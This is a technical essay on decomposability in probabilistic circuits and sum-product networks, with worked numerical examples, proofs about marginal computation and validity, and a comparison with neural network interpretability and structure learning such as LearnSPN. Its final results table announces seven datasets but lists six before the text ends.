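# Decomposability in probabilistic circuits and modularity in neural networks

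## Probabilistic circuits, neural networks and what it means to understand a model

A probabilistic circuit models how several uncertain quantities vary together. It is a graph that combines small probability distributions through sums and products to compute the probability of a complete set of values. The rules of construction restrict what a product may multiply, and the graph shows which variables each part depends on. An ordinary neural network has no such restriction. Training determines what its parts do, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out. Whether the built-in division makes a probabilistic circuit easier for a person to understand depends a good deal on what "understand" means.

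### Joint distributions and mixtures

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. Darwiche (2013), in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, uses an example with two true-or-false variables:

| A | B | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | 0.03 |
| true | false | 0.27 |
| false | true | 0.56 |
| false | false | 0.14 |

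The marginal probability of A is its probability regardless of the value of B. Adding the rows where A is true gives 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.30, and the same addition for B gives 0.59. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that A is true, which is 0.03/0.30 = 0.10. Given that A is false, the probability of B is 0.56/0.70 = 0.80. Two variables are independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, or equivalently, when every joint probability is the product of the marginals. A and B are far from independent, because the product of their marginals is 0.30 × 0.59 = 0.177, while their joint probability in the table is 0.03.

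Tables like this soon become impractical. Twenty true-or-false variables need over a million rows, and computing the marginal probability of one of them means adding up half a million numbers. Assuming all variables are independent would cut the table to twenty numbers, but that assumption holds in few interesting datasets. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2024) describes the usual compromise of assuming independence inside simple pieces and recovering flexibility by mixing the pieces.

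A mixture is a weighted average of distributions over the same variables, with weights that add up to 1. One can picture the data arising in two steps: something picks a component, with the weights as probabilities, and the component then produces the values. Nobody observes the pick, so it counts as a hidden (or latent) variable. Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, in *Probabilistic Circuits*, describe it as a selector, and it is the reason a mixture of independent pieces can represent dependence. Poon and Domingos (2012), in *Sum-Product Networks*, give a small case with three components:

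| Component | Weight | Probability that X1 is true | Probability that X2 is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Within each component, X1 and X2 are independent, so the probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.168. The marginals are 0.69 and 0.25, whose product is 0.1725, so the two variables are slightly dependent over the whole mixture. This dependence comes from the hidden choice of component. Seeing that X1 is true raises the probability of component 3 from 0.30 to about 0.39 and mostly lowers that of component 1, where X2 is more likely to be true. The probability of X2 therefore drops from 0.25 to about 0.243.

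### Building a probabilistic circuit

A probabilistic circuit has three kinds of node. An input node holds a distribution over one or a few variables, such as a single probability for a true-or-false variable or a bell curve for a measured quantity. A sum node takes a weighted average of its inputs and so represents a mixture. A product node multiplies its inputs. To evaluate the circuit, one feeds in the values of the variables and works through the graph to the last node, the root.

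Darwiche's table can be written as a circuit with two products and one sum, whose weights are 0.3 and 0.7. The product with weight 0.3 multiplies an input that equals 1 when A is true, and 0 otherwise, by a distribution in which B is true with probability 0.1. The product with weight 0.7 does the same for A false, with probability 0.8 for B. For A true and B false, the root gives 0.3 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0 × 0.2 = 0.27, as in the table. The choice at this sum node coincides with the value of A, so it is not really hidden. The three-component mixture has the same structure with one more product, but its choice does not correspond to any observed variable.

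The scope of a node is the set of variables it depends on. The scope of an input node is the set of variables in its distribution, and the scope of a sum or product is the union of the scopes of its inputs. In the small circuit, the two distributions over B have scope {B}, while both products and the root have scope {A, B}.

Smoothness requires all inputs of a sum node to have the same scope; Poon and Domingos call a network that obeys this rule "complete". Suppose X1 and X2 are binary, and a sum node averages, with equal weights, a distribution over X1 alone and a distribution over both variables. Adding the node's output over all four combinations of values counts the X1 distribution twice, once for each value of X2, so the total is 1.5 instead of 1. In *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, Peharz (2026) nevertheless treats smoothness as a rather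 cosmetic property, since one can either repair a circuit that lacks it or show that the circuit does not represent a distribution.

Product nodes obey decomposability, the rule that their inputs have disjoint scopes. Given both rules, and weights that add up to 1 at each sum, every node in the circuit is a proper distribution over its own scope. Peharz proves this by working upwards from the inputs. An average of distributions over the same variables is again a distribution, and so is a product of distributions over separate variables. Every node therefore has an exact probabilistic meaning, even in the middle of a very large circuit. The rules also make marginals easy to compute. Replacing a variable's input distributions with the constant 1 and evaluating the circuit once gives the marginal over the remaining variables. In the example, ignoring A gives 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59 for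 B. The amount of computation grows with the number of connections in the graph, however many rows the table would have had.

Models of this kind existed long before they were called probabilistic circuits. Darwiche's paper first appeared in 2000 (2013 is the date of a later posting). It showed how to turn a Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows mark direct dependence, into a polynomial that can simply be evaluated to answer questions. Arithmetic circuits came out of that work. According to *Sum-product networks* (París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez, 2020), Poon and Domingos introduced sum-product networks in 2011 as a modification of arithmetic circuits. Peharz counts learning the model directly from data among the main novelties. Several closely related models appeared around the same time, each with its own notation. In October 2020 Choi and colleagues proposed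 "probabilistic circuits" as the common name. They never finished the manuscript, but the field has largely adopted its vocabulary.

### Neural networks and mechanistic interpretability

A neural network also passes numbers through a graph. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs 3 and 4 and weights 2 and −1, such a neuron outputs 2, which is called its activation for that input. Neurons usually sit in layers, each feeding the next, and training adjusts the weights until the final output fits the examples. This procedure does not require a neuron in a middle layer to represent a probability or to depend on only some of the network's inputs.

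Peharz classes probabilistic circuits as neural networks with special constraints. This is defensible, but París and colleagues reserve "neural network" for ordinary networks, which avoids confusion. The two differ greatly in practice. A network trained to predict a label from features estimates one conditional distribution, and Peharz points out that there is no meaningful way to make it predict some of the features from the others while ignoring the label. A probabilistic circuit over the label and the features can make both predictions.

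Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as studying a trained network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They cite the comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The basic unit is the feature, an interpretable property that the network encodes, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Formally, a feature is a direction in activation space, which has one coordinate for each neuron's activation. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to say briefly what the neuron does. Researchers either observe activations or intervene by altering a component and recording what changes. Much of the work looks for mechanistic circuits, small subgraphs thought to carry out a given task. The claim that a subgraph carries out a task is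 a hypothesis and may be wrong, whereas the scope of a node in a probabilistic circuit can be read from the graph.

### Four tests of understanding

Understanding a model might mean being able to predict its output, say what a given part does, foresee the effect of a change, or notice when the model is wrong. All four are easy for the circuit over A and B. Anyone can compute its output on paper. The distribution containing 0.1 describes B when A is true. Raising that 0.1 to 0.2 raises the marginal probability of B by 0.3 × 0.1, from 0.59 to 0.62. Someone who knew that A and B usually occur together would see at once that 0.1 looks wrong.

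In larger models, a person can have one of these abilities without the other. Darwiche shows how to compute the sensitivity of a probability to every parameter at once, in time proportional to the size of the polynomial's factored form. A program can therefore give people useful information about the effect of a small change, even when no person could have predicted that effect.

Noticing an error is the most demanding of the four, because it needs knowledge from outside the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a case in which a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given asthma patients lower priority for the care that had lowered their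 risk. Someone could calculate this model's output correctly, describe the role of asthma in it and work out what would happen without it, and still see no problem. To notice the error, a reader has to know that asthma ought to make pneumonia more dangerous and be able to find the part of the model that conflicts with this.

Lipton instead distinguishes three senses of transparency. Simulatability means that a person, given the input and the parameters, can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability in Lipton's sense means that each input, parameter and calculation "admits an intuitive explanation". Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, for example, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution.

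Simulatability is close to predicting the output, with a time limit. It depends on the model's size, and Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same limit applies to probabilistic circuits. Choi and colleagues mention graphs with millions of connections, and standard evaluation visits every connection, whereas evaluating a decision tree follows a single path from root to leaf. Lipton's decomposability corresponds to saying what a part does. His algorithmic transparency matches none of the four tests, and his scheme has no separate category for foreseeing a change or noticing an error.

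Later authors have extended Lipton's scheme. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. To measure Lipton's decomposability, the survey asked how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval, which tests whether people can predict the effect of a change. A widely used review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats any simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's wording. A linear model with three anonymous inputs is easy to calculate by hand, but it is not decomposable in Lipton's sense. Lipton explicitly rules out anonymous features, because nobody can give an intuitive account of a part whose input has no known meaning.

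In work on interpretability, the use of "decomposability" has also drifted towards its use in probabilistic circuits. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still sorts models by Lipton's three senses, describes decomposability as the requirement that components "can be analyzed independently". This is easily confused with the disjoint-scope rule of probabilistic circuits, but a circuit can satisfy that rule without having parts that are intuitively meaningful. The three-component mixture satisfies it because each product multiplies a distribution over X1 by a distribution over X2. Yet component 2 is just a weight of 0.2 and two probabilities, and no one has explained what its cases have in common. Renaming X1 and X2 as "column 17" and "column 40" would leave the rule satisfied but remove what little intuitive meaning the parts had. París and colleagues, who advocate sum-product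 networks, grant that independencies are easier to read in a Bayesian network, where each node stands for a variable, than in a sum-product network, where each node stands for a probability function.

An intuitive explanation also doesn't need disjoint scopes. A doctor might use a risk score that multiplies a factor for age by a factor that depends on both age and smoking. The score would not be decomposable, because age occurs in both factors, but the doctor could still explain each factor to a patient in a sentence.

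## The disjoint-scope rule and the independence it asserts

Computing marginals efficiently and interpreting every node as a distribution both depend on decomposability. The rule also makes every product node a statement of independence, though usually a weaker one than it appears.

### The rule and a shortcut for checking it

X[N] denotes the scope of a node N. A product node is decomposable if, for any two different inputs N and M, X[N] and X[M] share no variables. A circuit is decomposable if all its product nodes are. The definition doesn't involve weights or probabilities, so one can check decomposability from the graph alone by working out the scopes from the circuit's inputs upwards and looking for an overlap at each product.

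París and colleagues give a test that doesn't use scopes, in which a product node is decomposable if and only if no node in the graph descends from two different inputs of the product. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If two inputs have a common descendant, they share the variables that descendant depends on, so the product isn't decomposable. But two inputs can also share a variable without sharing a node, because a circuit may contain several separate input distributions over the same variable. The survey includes an example, a product of two separate distributions over one variable V, which passes the test but isn't decomposable.

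The equivalence does hold if the graph includes each variable as a node at the bottom, connected to every input distribution that uses it. The scopes of two inputs then overlap exactly when some node, possibly just a variable, lies below both.

The disjoint-scope rule does not restrict sum nodes. The inputs of a sum may share any number of descendants, and this sharing helps limit the size of large circuits.

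In a small example adapted from París and colleagues, three true-or-false variables have these probabilities:

| A | Probability of this A | B | Probability of this B given A | Probability that C is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | 0.3 | true | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| true | 0.3 | false | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| false | 0.7 | true | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| false | 0.7 | false | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The root of the circuit is a sum node with weights 0.3 and 0.7. The child with weight 0.3 is a product of an input that equals 1 only when A is true and a smaller sum over B and C. That smaller sum has weights 0.4 and 0.6, and each of its two products combines a fixed value of B with the distribution over C for that value. The child with weight 0.7 is a product of an input that equals 1 only when A is false, a distribution over B and a distribution over C. The circuit is decomposable because the inputs to each product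 have disjoint scopes: {A} and {B, C} for the first product, {B} and {C} for each inner product, and {A}, {B} and {C} for the last.

### Why marginals take one pass

Summing the joint probability at the root over all values of the unwanted variables would require a number of terms that doubles with each unwanted binary variable. Peharz shows how the sum can instead be passed down from each node to its inputs until it reaches the input distributions.

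Take a sum node with two inputs N and M and weights v and w. Let z stand for the unwanted variables and y for the rest. Then

Σ_z [v N(y, z) + w M(y, z)] = v Σ_z N(y, z) + w Σ_z M(y, z).

The marginal of a mixture is the mixture of the marginals, with the same weights. This follows from the linearity of sums, or of integrals if the variables are continuous. Smoothness prevents the double counting described earlier.

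Now take a product node that multiplies N(u) by M(v), where u and v are values of two separate sets of variables. Suppose the unwanted variable x belongs to u. As x runs through its values, M(v) stays the same, so it can come out of the sum:

Σ_x N(u) M(v) = M(v) Σ_x N(u).

If a second unwanted variable is in v, its sum passes to M in the same way, so the marginal of the product is the product of the marginals. This is the only step that uses decomposability. If x occurred in both factors, M would also depend on x, and we could not move it outside the sum over x.

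At the bottom of the circuit, an input distribution over a single unwanted variable sums to 1, so replacing it with the constant 1 gives the right marginal. In the example, the probability that C is true is 0.3 × (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8) + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.366. Adding the four matching rows of the joint table (0.012, 0.144, 0.105 and 0.105) gives the same number. A conditional probability takes two passes. The probability that B is false and C is true is 0.144 + 0.105 = 0.249, and dividing this by 0.366 gives the probability that B is false given that C is true, about 0.68.

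Input distributions may also cover several variables, provided that one can compute their marginals. For example, one marginalizes a multivariate Gaussian by deleting the entries for the unwanted variables from its mean vector and covariance matrix.

The argument does not extend to finding the most probable combination of values, which replaces the sum over values with a maximum. A maximum passes through product nodes just as a sum does, again because the scopes are disjoint, but it does not pass through sum nodes. For example, an equal mixture of the distributions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6) over three values is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The second value is the most probable in the mixture, but neither component has its maximum there. París and colleagues report that this problem is NP-complete for sum-product networks in general, so no known efficient method always works.

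### Every node is a normalised distribution

The same two steps supply the details of Peharz's proof that each node is a proper distribution over its scope. Assume every input distribution adds up to 1 and the weights at each sum node are non-negative and add up to 1. Because the graph has no cycles, we can list the nodes so that each node comes after its inputs, with the input distributions first. The input distributions are normalised by assumption, which is the base case of the induction.

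Suppose every node earlier in the list is normalised. If the next node is a product of N(u) and M(v), its total over all values is (Σ_u N(u)) × (Σ_v M(v)) = 1 × 1 = 1. If it is a sum node, its total is the weighted sum of its inputs' totals. Those totals are all 1, so the node's total is the sum of the weights, which is also 1. All values are non-negative because the circuit only multiplies and adds non-negative numbers. The claim therefore holds for every node, including the root.

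The condition on the weights loses no generality, because any decomposable and smooth circuit with unnormalised weights has an equivalent with the same graph and normalised weights. Peharz warns, however, against rescaling each sum node separately. Suppose a root adds a normalised input N to a lower sum node, each with weight 1, and the lower node has weights 2 and 2. The lower node has total 4 and N has total 1, so the root's weights should become 0.8 for the lower node and 0.2 for N. Rescaling each node separately would make them both 0.5 and change the distribution. The correct procedure normalises the nodes from the bottom up and multiplies each node's original total into the weights above it.

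### When scopes overlap

Suppose a product node multiplies two input distributions over the same binary variable X. The first gives the two values of X probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for each value, so the total is 0.18. The one-pass method sums each input before multiplying, which gives 1 × 1 = 1.

The node is no longer a normalised distribution, and the shortcut for finding its total gives the wrong number. Dividing by 0.18 would normalise the output, giving each value probability 0.5, but this requires finding the true total first. With one variable, that only means adding the node's outputs for the two values. In a large circuit with overlapping scopes everywhere, there is no efficient general way to compute the total or the marginals.

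Some overlaps are harmless. If all variables take the values 0 and 1 and the only input functions are x and 1 − x, a product may contain x twice, because x² equals x. Poon and Domingos originally used a weaker rule, consistency, which allows such repetition but forbids a product from having x in one input and 1 − x in another. This turned out to gain little, because the repetitions can be removed by adding a moderate number of nodes. París and colleagues see no practical advantage in the weaker rule.

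### In what sense the rule is necessary

Some overlaps in scope are harmless, so decomposability is not necessary in every sense. *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (Martens and Medabalimi, 2014) identifies the sense in which it is necessary.

They start from validity, which Poon and Domingos had defined. A circuit is valid if the one-pass shortcut is always right. That is, for any set of variables and any range of values for each, summing the circuit's output over those ranges must give the same result as summing each input function over its range and then evaluating the circuit once. Poon and Domingos had shown that decomposability and smoothness together guarantee validity, but a valid circuit can lack both. An example is a circuit that computes (x × (1 − x) + 1) × y for variables with the values 0 and 1. It isn't decomposable, because it multiplies two functions of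 x, and it isn't smooth, because it adds a constant to a function of x.

The circuit is still valid. For both values of x, the product x(1 − x) is 0, so the output is y, and summing over x gives 2y. The shortcut replaces x and 1 − x by their sums, which are both 1, and gets (1 × 1 + 1) × y = 2y. It reaches the correct total because two errors cancel, with the product contributing 1 instead of 0 and the constant contributing 1 instead of 2. Replacing the two functions of x with the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) raises the true total to 2.18y, but the shortcut still gives 2y.

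Martens and Medabalimi therefore call a circuit strongly valid if it is valid for every possible choice of input functions, with the graph, the weights and the variable each input depends on held fixed. They prove that a circuit is strongly valid if and only if it is decomposable and smooth. The theorem assumes that all weights and constants are strictly positive and that no variable is "trivial", which for a discrete variable means that at least two of its values count.

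Both assumptions are mild, and both are needed. A circuit could otherwise multiply a forbidden product by a weight of 0, and the violation would not affect the output. And if a variable has only one possible value, any function of it is a constant, which can be multiplied any number of times.

The proof expands the circuit into a long sum of terms, each a positive number times a product of input functions. A product node multiplies one term from each input, in every possible combination. A sum node passes up every term from every input. Because all the numbers are positive, no terms cancel, so if a product anywhere in the graph combines two functions of the same variable, some term containing both reaches the root. One can then choose input functions for which the shortcut fails. In a decomposable and smooth circuit, by contrast, every term contains exactly one function of each variable.

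The result applies to circuits with positive weights whose shortcut for computing marginals must work for any choice of input functions. That requirement is reasonable when the input distributions are learned, since a shortcut that relied on accidental cancellations would have to be rechecked after every update. But the result covers only one way of computing marginals in one class of circuits, and decomposability isn't necessary for efficient marginals in general.

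Broadrick, Zhang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Polynomial Semantics of Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, explain this for binary variables using the polynomial that a circuit computes. Darwiche's table for A and B corresponds to the polynomial 0.03ab + 0.27ab′ + 0.56a′b + 0.14a′b′, where a is 1 if A may be true and a′ is 1 if A may be false, and likewise for B. Setting a = a′ = 1 ignores A, so with b = 1 and b′ = 0 the polynomial equals 0.03 + 0.56 = 0.59, the marginal probability that B is true. This works for any circuit that computes the polynomial, even one that is not decomposable. For example, a circuit can compute ab as half of (a + b)² − a² − b². The squares violate decomposability, but they cancel, so the marginals are still correct. The cancellation needs negative weights, so the example does not contradict Martens and Medabalimi.

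In such cases, the shortcut relies on multilinearity, which means that no variable in the polynomial is ever raised to a power above 1. Another example from Broadrick and colleagues is the polynomial p = 0.08x₁x₂ + 0.16x₁ + 0.12x₂ + 0.09, which gives the joint probability when each variable is set to 0 or 1. Because p is linear in x₁, its values at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 add up to twice its value at x₁ = 1/2. The marginal probability that x₂ is 1 is therefore 2 × (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.09) = 0.66, which matches p(0, 1) + p(1, 1) = 0.21 + 0.45. But if a circuit may compute a polynomial that is quadratic in each variable, finding marginals becomes as hard as a class of counting problems (the #P-hard ones) for which no efficient method is known. Broadrick and colleagues describe decomposability as the usual way to guarantee multilinearity.

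That guarantee is attractive partly because it is easy to check. Martens and Medabalimi prove that deciding whether a circuit is valid is co-NP-hard when the circuit may also have negative weights, so almost certainly no efficient test recognises every valid circuit of this kind. They leave the question open for positive weights.

The guarantee can require a larger circuit. A decomposable circuit cannot even square the value of a node. Martens and Medabalimi also show that no decomposable and smooth circuit of reasonable size, at any depth, can represent or even closely approximate a certain fairly simple distribution over n variables, although another algorithm can compute its marginals in roughly n^1.19 steps. Smoothness does not explain this limit, since they also show that one can always add it with at most a quadratic increase in size. Some functions require still larger circuits if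 nodes are never reused. Given unlimited size, a decomposable circuit can represent any distribution over discrete variables, so the rule restricts only how compactly one can write a distribution.

### Independence inside a branch

A decomposable product node treats the variables of its different inputs as independent. They can still be dependent in the model as a whole, as in the three-component mixture, and the dependence can be much stronger than in that example.

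Consider two binary variables X and Y and a mixture of two components with equal weight. In the first component X and Y are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 0.9. In the second they are also independent, and each equals 1 with probability 0.1. Both products are decomposable, with the scopes {X} and {Y}. Over the whole mixture, X equals 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and so does Y. If they were independent, both would equal 1 with probability 0.25. The circuit gives 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41:

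| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X = 1 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| X = 0 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The covariance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, and the two variables agree in 82% of cases. Each component has a covariance of zero, so all of this dependence comes from the sum node.

For two components in general, let w be the weight of the first, p₁ and p₂ the probabilities that X = 1 in each component, and q₁ and q₂ the probabilities that Y = 1. The covariance is w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂), which here is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. It is zero only if p₁ = p₂, q₁ = q₂, or one component has zero weight. Since two binary variables with zero covariance are independent, X and Y are independent in the mixture exactly when one of these conditions holds. A learned circuit will rarely meet any of them, since a mixture whose components give most variables the same probabilities would be of little use.

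In an extreme case given by Peharz, a mixture of Gaussians can approximate any density as closely as one likes, even if all the variables are independent within each Gaussian. Every product in such a model splits its scope completely, so a reader can't infer from the splits which variables are related.

If the root is a product node, the sets of variables under its children are independent in the whole distribution. The same holds for any product reachable from the root without passing through a sum node. A product below a sum node represents independence only within its own branch.

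### Context-specific independence

Context-specific independence is independence that holds under one condition and fails under another. In the three-variable example, when A is true, the probability of C is 0.1 if B is true and 0.8 if B is false. When A is false, the probability of C is 0.3 whatever B is. So B and C are independent in the context "A is false", and the branch of the circuit with weight 0.7 has separate inputs for them. They are not independent overall, because the probability of C is about 0.25 if B is true and 0.47 if B is false.

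A Bayesian network would draw an arrow from B to C to allow for the dependence when A is true, and the graph alone would not show that the arrow is idle when A is false. In the circuit, the independence shows up as a missing node, because one distribution over C serves for both values of B. (The caption of the figure in which París and colleagues merge these nodes states a different condition, which does not match their own formulas.)

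This example is unusually easy to interpret because the context is the value of A, which is observable. According to París and colleagues, a sum node represents a variable of the model if each of its inputs contains an indicator for a different value of that variable. They point out that many papers overlook such cases and treat every sum node as a hidden variable.

The mixture of X and Y does not meet the condition. Its two products have no indicator attached, so the context "first component" does not correspond to any value of X or Y. Observing data only changes the probability of the context. The first component has probability 0.5 before any observation, 0.9 if X = 1, and about 0.99 if Y = 1 as well. If X = 1 and Y = 0, the probability is 0.5 again, even though every variable in the model has been observed. Cases where X and Y differ make up 18% of the distribution. A rule about observed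 variables can approximate a hidden choice, but no such rule could always be right here.

Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016), in *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*, make the idea of a hidden choice exact for circuits with many layers. They assign each sum node a hidden variable with one value per input. The node's weights are the probabilities of those values, given that the choices at the sum nodes higher up lead to this one. Earlier accounts did not define the variable's probabilities for cases where those choices lead elsewhere and the node is not used. Peharz and colleagues add a "twin" node that supplies arbitrary probabilities for those cases without changing the distribution of the observed variables. They regard this extended circuit mainly as a theoretical tool and advise against building it in most cases.

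The context of a product node is therefore a series of choices, one at each sum node on the way down from the root. The three-variable circuit has only three complete series, with probabilities 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.7. Each leads to a distribution in which A, B and C are all independent. The number grows quickly in larger circuits. A product of ten sum nodes with two inputs each allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of choices. Because circuits reuse nodes, a single product may also appear in several otherwise unrelated contexts.

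Whether the context is hidden also depends on how someone wrote the circuit. The table for X and Y has a second decomposable circuit, built like the one for Darwiche's A and B. It has two branches of weight 0.5, one for X = 1, in which Y equals 1 with probability 0.82, and one for X = 0, in which that probability is 0.18. The probability that X and Y both equal 1 is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, as before, and the other three entries also match. Here the context is the value of X, and the independence inside each branch is trivial because X is constant there. The two circuits assign the same probability to every dataset about X and Y, so no amount of such data could show whether there are two hidden groups in which X and Y are unrelated.

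### Structured decomposability

Ordinary decomposability allows different product nodes to divide the same scope in different ways. One branch of a circuit over four variables might separate {X1, X2} from {X3, X4}, while another separates {X1, X3} from {X2, X4}. The hidden choice at the root would then determine which variables are grouped together.

Structured decomposability rules this out by requiring all product nodes with the same scope to split it in the same way. In a smooth circuit with a single root, one can then write down all the splits as one tree. The root's scope has a single partition, each part of it has a single partition, and so on down. For four variables the tree might look like this:

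```
            {X1, X2, X3, X4}
             /            \
        {X1, X2}        {X3, X4}
         /    \          /    \
       X1      X2      X3      X4
```

Researchers call this a variable tree. A circuit that follows it may contain any number of products over all four variables, but each must multiply a factor over {X1, X2} by a factor over {X3, X4}. A product with the scope {X1, X3} cannot occur.

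A fixed tree simplifies the calculation. Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *A Quantum Information Theoretic Approach to Tractable Probabilistic Models*, defines structured circuits in terms of such a tree and notes that they are fairly straightforward to run on modern AI chips. Each position in the tree holds a list of distributions over its scope. To compute a parent's list, the circuit multiplies every entry in the left child's list by every entry in the right child's list, then takes weighted averages of the products.

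The mixture of X and Y fits this scheme. For X = 1 the list at X is (0.9, 0.1), and for Y = 1 the list at Y is the same. The four products are 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. Averaging them with weights 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5 gives 0.41. A weight of 0.25 on each gives 0.25, and X and Y are independent. Both cases use the same tree and input distributions, so whether the two sides of a split are related depends on the weights and cannot be determined from the tree alone.

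The stricter rule can make a circuit larger. Suppose X1 to X4 are fair coins, where X3 always copies X1, X4 always copies X2, and the two pairs are independent. A circuit that may split the variables into {X1, X3} and {X2, X4} needs only one product at the top. The tree above puts each copy on the opposite side from its original. A circuit that follows it needs four products at the top, one for each combination of X1 and X2, because the two sides must be independent within each product. With ten such pairs, all separated by the first split, it needs 1,024. A better tree would fix this example. But if the copying followed one pattern in half of the cases and another in the rest, a circuit with ordinary decomposability could use a different split for each half, while a structured circuit would have to use one tree for both.

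## Where the partitions come from and whether they are unique

There are seven ways to divide four variables into two groups and 524,287 ways to divide twenty, and every one of these partitions satisfies decomposability. In practice, the partition comes from statistical tests, a random draw or a model that somebody wrote. How much we can learn from it about the variables depends on where it came from and whether a different partition would have worked just as well.

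### Growing a circuit with LearnSPN

The best-known method for learning partitions from data is LearnSPN, which Gens and Domingos (2013), in *Learning the Structure of Sum-Product Networks*, proposed as the first algorithm to exploit the full expressiveness of these models. It starts from a table with one row per case and one column per variable, and repeats these steps:

1. Test every pair of variables for independence and link the pairs that appear dependent.
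2. If the links leave two or more separate groups of variables, create a product node with one input per group, and start again on the columns of each group.
3. If all the variables hang together, sort the rows into clusters of similar cases, create a sum node with one input per cluster, and start again on the rows of each cluster.
4. Stop when one variable is left. If too few rows remain for a test, treat all the remaining variables as independent.

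*A Minimalistic Approach to Sum-Product Network Learning for Real Applications* (2016) describes the clustering step as fitting a mixture in which the variables are independent within each cluster. The step assigns each row to a single cluster, restarts several times and penalises large numbers of clusters.

Suppose 100 rows record three binary variables, X, Y and Z. X and Y are both 1 in 41 rows and both 0 in another 41. Only X is 1 in nine rows, and only Y is 1 in the other nine. These are the proportions of the earlier mixture of X and Y. Z is unrelated to both. A common test statistic, G, multiplies each observed count by the logarithm of observed over expected, adds up the results and doubles the total. If X and Y were independent, the expected count in each of the four cells would be 25, so G = 2 × (82 × ln 1.64 + 18 × ln 0.36), or about 44. This is above 3.84, the cut-off at the usual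 5% level, so LearnSPN links X and Y, and the root becomes a product that separates {X, Y} from {Z}.

LearnSPN then has to cluster the rows for X and Y. One stable solution clusters them by the value of X, which produces the earlier circuit with one branch for X = 1 and one for X = 0. Clustering by the value of Y is equally stable and also reproduces the table exactly. The random starting point can therefore determine which variable defines the context.

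The partition also depends on the threshold. With only 20 rows, in which X and Y agree 16 times (eight times at each value) and differ four times, G is about 7.7. That is above the cut-off at the 5% level but below 10.83, the cut-off at the 0.1% level. The 5% threshold therefore leads to a sum node, and the 0.1% threshold to a product node that treats X and Y as independent.

In wide tables, a lenient test for dependence has the opposite drawback. Two unrelated groups of ten variables have 100 pairs between them, and one false alarm is enough to join the groups. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarm is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) at the 5% level and about 90% at the 0.1% level. The standard algorithm sets the threshold by grid search, trying several values and keeping the one that works best. A product node therefore depends on a threshold tuned for the performance of the whole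 model, which may not be the right one for judging a particular independence.

The order of the steps also affects the result. Each round of clustering leaves fewer rows, so dependence becomes harder to detect further down. After five rounds of halving, 1,000 rows become about 31 per branch. A split at that depth may mean only that there were too few rows to detect a dependence, or the stopping rule may have produced it without a test. LearnSPN also never revisits an earlier decision.

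Trapp, Peharz and colleagues (2019) object in *Bayesian Learning of Sum-Product Networks* that LearnSPN and its variants improve the structure locally without declaring an overall objective, so there is no stated criterion for preferring one partition to another. The designer's role is even more visible in current software such as SPFlow, an open-source library that lets the user change the independence test, the clustering method and the minimum numbers of rows and variables.

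### Partitions drawn at random

If learned partitions capture something important about the data, replacing them with random ones should make a model worse. Peharz, Vergari and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Random Sum-Product Networks*. Their procedure randomly splits the variables in half, keeps splitting each half down to a chosen depth, and repeats the whole process several times. Each set of variables has several sum nodes or input distributions, and each split has a product for every pair of nodes from its two sides. This structure is fixed before the data are used to train the weights. With two levels of splits, ten repetitions and ten nodes for each set below the root, the circuit has 21,000 sum weights.

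The comparison used 20 standard datasets. The score is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to an unseen row, averaged over the test rows, so values closer to zero are better. These are the results for seven of the datasets:

| Dataset | LearnSPN | LearnSPN with randomised tests | Random partitions | ID-SPN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLTCS | −6.11 | −6.37 | −6.01 | −6.02 |
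| Netflix | −57.33 | −59.84 | −56.85 | −56.36 |
| Book | −35.89 | −35.67 | −34.68 | −34.14 |
| Accidents | −30.04 | −40.23 | −35.49 | −26.98 |
| Pumsb | −24.78 | −42.42 | −32.53 | −22.41 |
| DNA | −82.52 | −99.27 | −97.23 | −81.21 |
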